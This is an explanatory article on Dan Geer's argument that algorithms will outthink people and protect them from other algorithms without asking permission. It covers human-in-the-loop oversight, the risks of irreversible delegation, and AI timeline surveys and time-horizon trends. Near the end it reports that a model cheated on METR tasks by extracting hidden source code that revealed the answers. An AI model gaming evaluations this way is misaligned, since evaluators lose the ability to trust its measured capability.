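# The argument that algorithms will surpass human intelligence within a generation and be trusted to protect us from other algorithms

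## The argument and its terms

People already use software to defend themselves against other software. Spam filters discard messages sent by other programs, and antivirus programs lock away suspicious files before their owners can open them. According to one argument about artificial intelligence (AI), machines will exceed human intelligence within about a generation, and people will then depend on them for protection against other machines, with the protecting machines acting without asking anyone first. "Algorithm" strictly means a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, but in this argument it means any program that makes decisions, including programs that learn their rules from data.

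Dan Geer, an American security researcher, made this argument in spring 2015, when he was chief information security officer at In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies. In *Where the Science is Taking Us in Cybersecurity*, a talk at a Georgetown University conference, Geer (2015) predicted that algorithms would be smarter than people "within the career lifetime of nearly everyone in this room". People would therefore call on algorithms to protect them from other algorithms, which they could not do themselves, "and to ask no permission in so doing". Geer then asked whether society should bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, or relax and enjoy the inevitable.

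### How Geer reaches the conclusion

Most of the reasoning behind the "therefore" in that sentence comes earlier in the talk and has little to do with intelligence. Geer starts from finance, where once one firm trades at machine speed, every other firm must do so too. Regulators restrain predatory trading to some degree, but nobody restrains predatory hacking comparably, and attackers have no ageing systems to slow them down. He therefore calls handing protection to machines "inevitable". Most of the tools he had in mind were fairly simple. They learn what normal activity looks like from large amounts of data and treat departures from it as suspect. He left it to policy discussion whether such tools would have time to consult a human operator, but added that he was certain they would not.

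The talk gives two reasons why people might delegate to algorithms. Speed and competition could push them to hand over work they could do themselves, given a week, even if programs never became cleverer than they were in 2015. Superior intelligence would explain why they also hand over work they could not do at all, and whose results they might be unable to check.

Geer named no year, but in the delivery draft of the talk, Geer credited the forecast to *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The forecast date in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode is 2045, by which time people are predicted to be able to multiply their intelligence many millions of times. That forecast is about people augmented by machines. Geer took a slightly different idea from it, that algorithms will outthink the people they serve.

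A generation here means 25 to 30 years. Counted from 2015, it ends between 2040 and 2045, which fits Kurzweil's date. Geer's phrase about careers, taken literally, sets an earlier deadline. An attendee aged 45 in 2015 would reach 65 in 2035, and "nearly everyone" at a professional conference must include many people of that age. If the same claim were made in 2020, the deadline would fall between 2045 and 2050.

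Two years after the talk, Geer thought the change was closer. In *Letting Go of the Steering Wheel*, a 2017 column for the computing association USENIX, he pointed to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking tournament in which only programs competed, held by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2016. He concluded from it that programs would shortly do security work that had until then needed human experts, with intelligence itself "soon to follow", though he again gave no year.

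### The premises

Geer never numbered his steps. Laid out in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines will exceed human intelligence within a generation.
2. Harmful algorithms will act too fast, or in too great a number, for people to respond.
3. Automated defences can match them.
4. Asking a person's permission will cost more than it saves.
5. So people will delegate protection to machines that act without permission.

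The premise about intelligence is a vague forecast, because Geer does not say what the machines will be smarter at. A program might surpass every human analyst at spotting an intrusion and still misjudge which of a hospital's computers can safely go offline.

The premise about speed and number mixes present fact with forecast. Programs already act faster than people can read, so only the scale remains to be predicted. Geer's 2017 column cites projections of 1,000 radios per person by 2025 and 45 trillion networked sensors by 2035, and he infers that nobody can supervise that many devices; people can only deploy them and let them run. He adds that bandwidth also limits supervision. A device may sense far more than it can transmit, so a distant person could not see what it detects even with plenty of time to look. He notes that engineers working on fighter aircraft want planes to act with more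 autonomy partly to reduce the data they must send.

One premise of Geer's argument is that automated defences can match automated attacks. This is a question about technology, and his own statements cast doubt on it. *A Rubicon* (2018) treats a permanent structural advantage for attackers over defenders as the conservative assumption. In a late 2024 interview, The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, he said he believed the advantage still existed. Defenders could still delegate to algorithms if this premise is false, because a defender who is losing at machine speed will not obviously do better at human speed.

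The premise about permission depends on value judgements, so measurement alone can't settle it. Waiting for a person's approval allows damage to happen during the wait, but it prevents the damage a machine would do through mistakes the person would have caught. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of damage. A protective system raises a false alarm when it acts against something harmless, and misses when it lets something harmful through. Geer warned in 2015 that full automation maximises the harm from false alarms. He gave the example of deliberately obscure internet traffic, which may come from paedophiles or from dissidents calling people to arms against a tyranny. A system that learns what is normal and blocks the rest is equally likely to block either. Someone still has to judge how many dissidents it is acceptable to silence to stop one criminal, however fast the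 hardware becomes.

These premises lead to a prediction about how companies, agencies and armies will behave. The prediction could come true even if some of the premises are false, because organisations often act on mistaken beliefs.

### Protective tasks, delegation and the loop

A protective task aims to prevent harm by detecting, blocking, repairing or overruling something another program does. Geer described a modest example in The Record's *Cybersecurity guru Dan Geer on quantum computing, the future of security*, an interview from around the end of 2020. A large bank had a program that quickly cancelled the login credentials of anyone who left the company. In case this program went wrong, the bank set a second program to watch it. If 100 people seemed to have lost their jobs in the last five minutes, the second program stopped the cancellations and alerted the head of operations. Geer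 said the second program had saved the bank at least twice.

The watching program in that story only counts, which requires no intelligence. A guardian is an AI system meant to oversee or defend against other algorithms. It would do the same sort of work in cases where counting is not enough.

Delegation means giving a system the authority to take a class of actions, not just recommend them. It is easy to confuse with automation and autonomy. Kroll (2021) distinguishes automation, which puts a task into tools and rules, from autonomy, the property of acting without further input from a human operator. Both terms describe what a system does, while delegation describes what its owner allows it to do. That authority can be very narrow. For example, the bank gave its second program the authority to stop the first one and left every later decision to a person.

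The usual way to describe how much authority people keep over a system is by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system observes, decides and acts. For example, a program might monitor the computers in an office and disconnect an infected one from the network so that the infection cannot spread. With a human in the loop, the program alerts an analyst and waits, and the infected computer stays connected to the others until the analyst approves the disconnection. With a human on the loop, the program disconnects the computer at once and notifies the analyst, who can reconnect it if the alarm was false. With the human out of the loop, the program disconnects the computer and may log the action, but no one has the job of approving or stopping it in time to matter.

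Geer's phrase about asking no permission rules out only a program that waits for human approval. It is compatible with a program that an analyst watches and can override, and also with one that nobody watches. These futures are very different, and the difference often lies in staffing more than in design. If nobody works the night shift, the same program with the same reconnect button has a human on the loop at noon and out of it at three in the morning. Whether anyone can undo the action also matters. An analyst can reconnect a computer in moments, but can do nothing useful after a program erases an infected disk.

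The meaning of "in the loop" can be just as unclear. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law article, defines the phrase, warns that the definition is misleading and causes trouble for regulation, and surveys laws that require or encourage a human in the loop. An analyst who receives 500 requests a day and approves each within two seconds satisfies the definition used here, but may not prevent any mistakes.

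In the 2015 talk, Geer argued that any important control needs an override, for medical emergencies among other things. Outside national security, he said, each use of the override is close to a failure and must not go unnoticed. His standard for good security engineering was "No silent failure". A system with no human in the loop can meet that standard only if it reliably alerts people to its own mistakes, which Geer called an unsolved problem.

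### "Will" and "should"

Geer is closer to an opponent than an advocate of what he predicts. In the 2015 talk he said that on artificial intelligence he sided with Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, all of whom had publicly voiced alarm about it. In *A Rubicon* he described delegation to algorithms as already under way, with security strategy now centred on using algorithms against algorithms. He argued that a society may be unable to stay free unless it stops "the ascendancy of algorithms". He also wrote that nobody should trust an algorithm that nobody can verify, and asked in particular for "interrogatability", meaning that people can examine, on demand, why a program made a given decision.

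He feared that delegation would be hard to reverse, because the more useful people find an automated system, the more data they feed it. The more data it has to process, the more its efficiency matters, and in his view the most efficient algorithms are the hardest to interrogate. Past some level of dependence, the delegation can't be reversed. At a conference in Boston in 2017, Threatpost reported, he said that turning decisions over to machines is safe "if and only if that delegation can be withdrawn", which requires people to maintain the means of doing without the machines.

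The National Interest's *Achieving True Cybersecurity Is Impossible* separates the prediction from the recommendation even more sharply. It predicts that calls to replace slow humans with fast machines will keep growing, but regards the result as dangerous. A country that doesn't automate its defences may lose everything to a rival that does, but it may also lose everything if it automates them without understanding how the machines reach their conclusions. On this account, each side can hand its defences to machines while believing that doing so is a mistake.

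That possibility means the prediction and the recommendation need different evidence. The prediction can come true if the people in charge merely believe that asking permission does more harm than good, or fear that their rivals believe it. For the recommendation to be right, that belief has to be correct, after counting the false alarms and deciding how much they matter. Evidence that firms are removing human approval from their defences therefore supports the prediction much more than the recommendation. Popularity is weak evidence of safety in other fields too. Literary Hub's *Autonomous Everything* describes Deep Patient, a machine-learning system that predicts schizophrenia, diabetes and some cancers, in many cases better than human experts, although nobody can explain how. According to the piece, people on the whole prefer the more accurate system, and they let algorithms become more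 autonomous for the same reason. They are relying on a track record, which is a reasonable basis for trust while conditions stay the same, but a security system faces opponents who work to change them.

Geer's own advice shows how strong the pressure to automate is. In 2018 he considered cutting the time needed to repair a failure to zero, but objected that instant recovery means having no people in the loop, "meaning runaway trains". In an interview in late 2024, he recommended instant recovery as the default for as long as nobody knows whether software flaws are rare enough to be worth finding one by one. He also wondered whether one AI would need a second AI to monitor it, and how much electricity that would take.

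In his 2017 column, Geer asked whether a human in the loop is "a liability or a failsafe" and gave reasons for both answers. People react too slowly to many attacks, but the more important a decision is, the more vital it is that a person takes part in it. The conflict hardly arises with a suspicious laptop, because the decision is urgent but minor. It becomes acute when a program has seconds to decide whether to shut down the control system of a power grid that may be under attack.

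## What surveys and forecasting panels predict

Forecasts of machines smarter than people are much older than Geer's talk. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the century ended, but nobody did. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess.

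Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 2023, thirty years later, the best chatbots could pass professional exams but still made mistakes on simple puzzles. He therefore missed his main date, though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

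Kurzweil, whose 2045 date is the basis for Geer's forecast, has also predicted since 1999 that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who chat by text with a person and a machine could not tell which was which.

That record is poor, though very short. How far ahead the forecasts looked is more worrying than their errors. Good looked 35 years ahead, Vinge 30, and Kurzweil 30 and then 40. Forecasters risk little by always predicting about a generation ahead, since few people will be around to check. If newer forecasts looked equally far ahead, there would be little reason to believe Geer's premise about intelligence.

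### How a survey produces a median year

Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will overtake people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in autumn 2023. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. They had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

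Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Someone might say 10% within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero and climbs towards certainty. They then averaged the curves at every year:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to arrival within $t$ years, and $n$ is the number of respondents. The headline year is the year the average reaches 50%.

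That year can differ a lot from the typical respondent's own even-odds date. Suppose one researcher gives 50% at 10 years and 90% at 25, while another gives 10% at 25 years and 50% at 60. Their probabilities at 25 years average 50%, so the survey's date for the pair is 25 years away, but the midpoint of their own even-odds dates is 35 years away. The choice of curve also matters, because every gamma curve eventually approaches certainty and so cannot properly represent someone who thinks machines may never do everything. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

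With this method, the 2023 answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years closer in one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In the previous six years it had moved by only one year, from 2061. The larger sample in 2023 gave a more precise estimate of the average, but individual researchers still disagreed widely.

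### Why similar questions give answers decades apart

Grace and colleagues asked about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Respondents who supplied years put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put them 34 years away. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey team weights them equally. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057. Geer's generation ends between 2040 and 2045, so only the estimate from the fixed-probability question supports him.

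The gap between tasks and occupations is much larger. Grace and colleagues asked 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. These dates are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had similar gaps.

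Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted. Some people may have read "occupations" as including physical work and "tasks" as excluding it, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The order of the questions also differed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. The most common category for that last occupation was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own field. Thinking about specific jobs first may make full automation harder to believe in.

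The headline figures exclude the answers about occupations. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes that omission as a bias. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the view of AI researchers has chosen the question with the earlier answer, though nobody has shown that it is the better question.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the median forecasts as 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. The gap between the two medians had narrowed to 56 years.

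Survey respondents in 2016 expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and those in 2024 expected it in 18. The expected date therefore moved about 19 years earlier, whereas in the early forecasts it kept moving later as time passed.

In an older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) set the bar lower, at a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance of such a machine around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

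### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month. In April and May 2026 its organisers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events.

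Both dates assume that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The organisers first asked how likely this was, and the median answer was 80%. Assuming it happened, the experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065, at around 2057. The calculation is rough, since it combines medians of separate answers, but it moves the forecast from comfortably within a generation of 2026 to just outside it.

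LEAP's date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042, even though its definition is easier to meet and its panel answered 16 months later, after rapid progress. The definition doesn't require AGI to fold laundry or wire a house, and it allows the system to cost five times as much as a person. Part of the difference may come from the requirements that the system be on sale and that most panellists recognise it, since both could take years after the first working version. Economists and policy researchers may also expect slower progress than people who publish at AI conferences.

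Asking what a panel will think has already caused one misreading. In an earlier LEAP wave, the organisers asked what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that a "rapid" scenario best matched events. The average expert answered 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the claim. But a forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" believes that it has no chance of winning a majority. The institute changed the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

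### Who answers

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received replies to about 10% of them. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies, who see the strongest systems first, were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the opposite concern, that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits such as career stage, which researchers can look up for people who never reply, but they can't look up what those people think about AI.

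Who takes part can greatly affect a survey's results. The website AI Digest recruited most of the 421 participants in its forecasting survey on 2025 AI progress through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. AI Impacts used the same definition at about the same time and got 2042. The two surveys summarise answers differently, which may explain some of the 12-year gap, but most of it probably comes from who took part. Answers also vary with background within a single survey. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest.

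In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about when AGI would arrive, defining it as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52.4% also thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. With only 103 respondents, the survey is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows how far a looser definition can bring the date forward.

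### How the forecasters have scored

It is too early to check forecasts for 2047, but many of the same groups also made short-range forecasts whose dates have passed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares 18 months of progress with what experts, superforecasters, company leaders and he himself had expected. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

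Forecasters underestimated AI progress most strikingly on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. In August 2025 Todd forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, expecting faster progress than most of the LEAP panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again well above average, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

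Forecasters also underestimated time horizons. Most expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. AI reached that level in April, while LEAP's panellists were answering the same question. The measured horizon was 1.5 hours when their survey opened on 20 April, and their median forecasts for December were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

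Revenue is a useful check because it measures what customers will pay for rather than how well models do on tests. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

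The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews predictions from a tournament that began in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

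The AI Digest's enthusiasts, however, did well on several tests. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, they expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. They forecast $16 billion in combined revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, little more than half the actual $30.4 billion. Their worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. That score is the most relevant to Geer's argument, and even people who expected machines to overtake humanity within a few years underestimated it.

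Company leaders' forecasts did better in Todd's scoring than their reputation suggests. He found them slightly too optimistic, with things promised in six months taking between six and 18 months. Some of their misses are well known. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) counts that as a failure, along with a forecast by Anthropic's security chief that AI "employees" with their own logins would be at work in companies within a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected more entry-level office jobs to have gone by now and is "delighted to be wrong", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave their leaders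 a reason to talk up the technology and reassure people about jobs.

Dario Amodei's forecasts that AI will surpass people in general remain untested. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes him in January 2025 expecting "powerful capabilities" in two to three years, and a year later expecting AI to be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend continued. The period covered by the first forecast ends in January 2028.

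### The mathematics forecast

The largest error concerns mathematics. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The answer was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

An OpenAI system solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 28 years ahead of the median. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in a language that computers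 can check, and that two independent groups confirmed it a day later. Since September, AI had also helped to solve hundreds of other long-standing problems.

Forecasters were slow to react to AI's progress in mathematics. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Todd had given a 7% chance to AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. LEAP's experts were less wrong in 2025, though they answered an easier question. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the most optimistic quarter gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%.

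The survey answers were also hard to reconcile with each other before any of this happened. In December 2024, researchers expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but not to solve a famous open problem until 2054. It is odd to expect machines better than every living mathematician to fail at the problem for twelve more years, though this is possible, since no mathematician has solved it either. Respondents probably never compared the two dates, which came from separate questions.

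### Whether the general forecasts are too slow as well

The researchers' record, including their 28-year error on mathematics, gives some reason to think that their 2042 forecast is far too late, but doesn't prove it. The date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in each round since 2016, and someone who expects the next revision to go the same way should revise now. The December 2024 answers also came before almost all the results that Todd scored.

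High-level machine intelligence requires AI to do every task, so its date depends only on the task AI masters last. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected a Millennium-type mathematics problem to take longest of 39 tasks, at 27 years. They expected writing a high-quality machine-learning paper to take 19 years and installing the electrical wiring in a new home to take 17. AI has now solved such a mathematics problem, which removes what researchers saw as the final obstacle but also shows that they could not tell which task would come last. It could be one they expected sooner, such as the wiring.

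Mathematics is also unusual because a computer can check a proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Employment has held steady, which is consistent with that possibility, but employers can also be slow to adopt tools that already work.

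So far, accuracy on short-range questions has done little to show whose long-range forecasts are right. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that the two groups scored about equally well on the year's questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks.

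The scoring therefore justifies moving the survey dates earlier, though nobody can calculate from it by how much. The case is strongest for work that a computer can check, which includes some security work. A program can test whether an attack succeeds or whether a repaired server still runs, but it can't so easily test whether taking the server offline was worth the disruption. A guardian needs to surpass people only at security, not at every task, so Geer's argument could prove correct well before high-level machine intelligence arrives. Forecasters who extrapolate measured trends, such as the AI Futures Project, expect superhuman AI researchers sooner still. The surveys' main dates don't indicate whether people will hand over authority, because AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore adoption and LEAP asked only whether a suitable product would exist.

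The table below uses two tests for "within a generation": whether the predicted date falls within 30 years of when the question was asked, and whether it falls by 2045, the latest year a generation starting with Geer's talk could end.

| Source | Date asked | Definition | Median year | Within 30 years of asking | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | Partly | Partly |
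| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | No | No |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Every task | 2060 | No | No |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Every task | 2047 | Yes | No |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | No | No |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | Yes | Yes |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | No | No |
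| Epoch AI, on AI Digest | Around the start of 2025 | Every task | 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Non-physical work, if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050 | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | Yes | No |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 2029–2031 | Yes | Yes |

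## Forecasts from measured trends in AI

Forecasters can estimate when machines will overtake people by extrapolating a quantity that has grown steadily, instead of asking researchers. Such a forecast is only as reliable as the link between that quantity and intelligence.

### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil's forecasts rest largely on computing power. The amount of computation that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades, and he expects the growth to continue. Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army War College's class of 2017, made a plain version of the argument in War Room, the college's online journal. Sullivan expected that, if exponential growth continued, within thirty years one desktop machine would probably outdo all the human brains that have ever existed put together.

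Even the arithmetic is doubtful. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 33,000-fold in thirty years. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so a desktop that already matched one brain would need about 37 more doublings to match them all, which would take more than 70 years at that rate. To do it in thirty, computing power would have to double every ten months.

A faster trend could make the arithmetic work, but it would not show that processing power leads to intelligence. A computer a million times faster, running today's payroll software, would do the same task in less time. Sullivan concedes that a super-powerful computer is not automatically super-intelligent. He then finds it easy to imagine a kind of sentience emerging from enough of that power, after which the machine would improve its own code, but imagining this does not explain how it would happen.

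Machine learning partly explains how more processing power leads to more capable AI. Companies use extra computation to train larger networks on more data, and the resulting models can do things that earlier ones could not. But forecasters can only find out how much more these models can do by measuring their performance, and they can then extrapolate from those measurements instead of from processing power.

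### Time horizons

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses a suite of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for running programs and editing files, then attempts each task six times.

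Longer tasks are usually harder, so the agent succeeds less often as length increases. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{s}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $s$ sets how steeply that chance falls. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and $s$ is 1. The curve gives it an 80% chance on two-hour tasks, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the answer.

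An agent with an eight-hour horizon typically works for much less than eight hours, because agents finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Its 50% chance of success on eight-hour tasks is an average, and the chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

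In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger suite of 228 tasks. The 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. If the doubling time $d$ stays constant, the time needed to get from a horizon $H_0$ to a longer one $H$ is

$$T=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

METR's 80% horizon, published in May 2026, was 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a convenient starting point because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there would take 5.75 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 9.3.

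| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches a working month | 80% horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | June 2029 | May 2031 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | October 2027 | August 2028 |

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 131 days per doubling, that error would shift the forecast dates by only about five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might also bias the doubling time. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours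 or more, and had estimated the rest.

Cheating can distort the figures much more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on several tasks, once by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is about 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, but more than 270 hours if they count as successes, which is far beyond what the suite can measure reliably. The two figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which amounts to over a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

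### Why no time horizon marks human equivalence

There is no good way to say which row and column of the table correspond to a machine as capable as a person. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, long used time horizons to predict the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. But in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon corresponds to such a system, or whether any finite one does.

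METR measures how long tasks take people it hires, who see each task cold, like a new employee or a contractor. Someone who knows the codebase might need a fraction of the time, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. Its tasks are unusually clean, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

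Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. That is fast progress, but agents still succeeded only about half the time on tasks that would take a person a few hours, and the estimates cover OpenAI's own models working on its own research. Success rates also varied greatly by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

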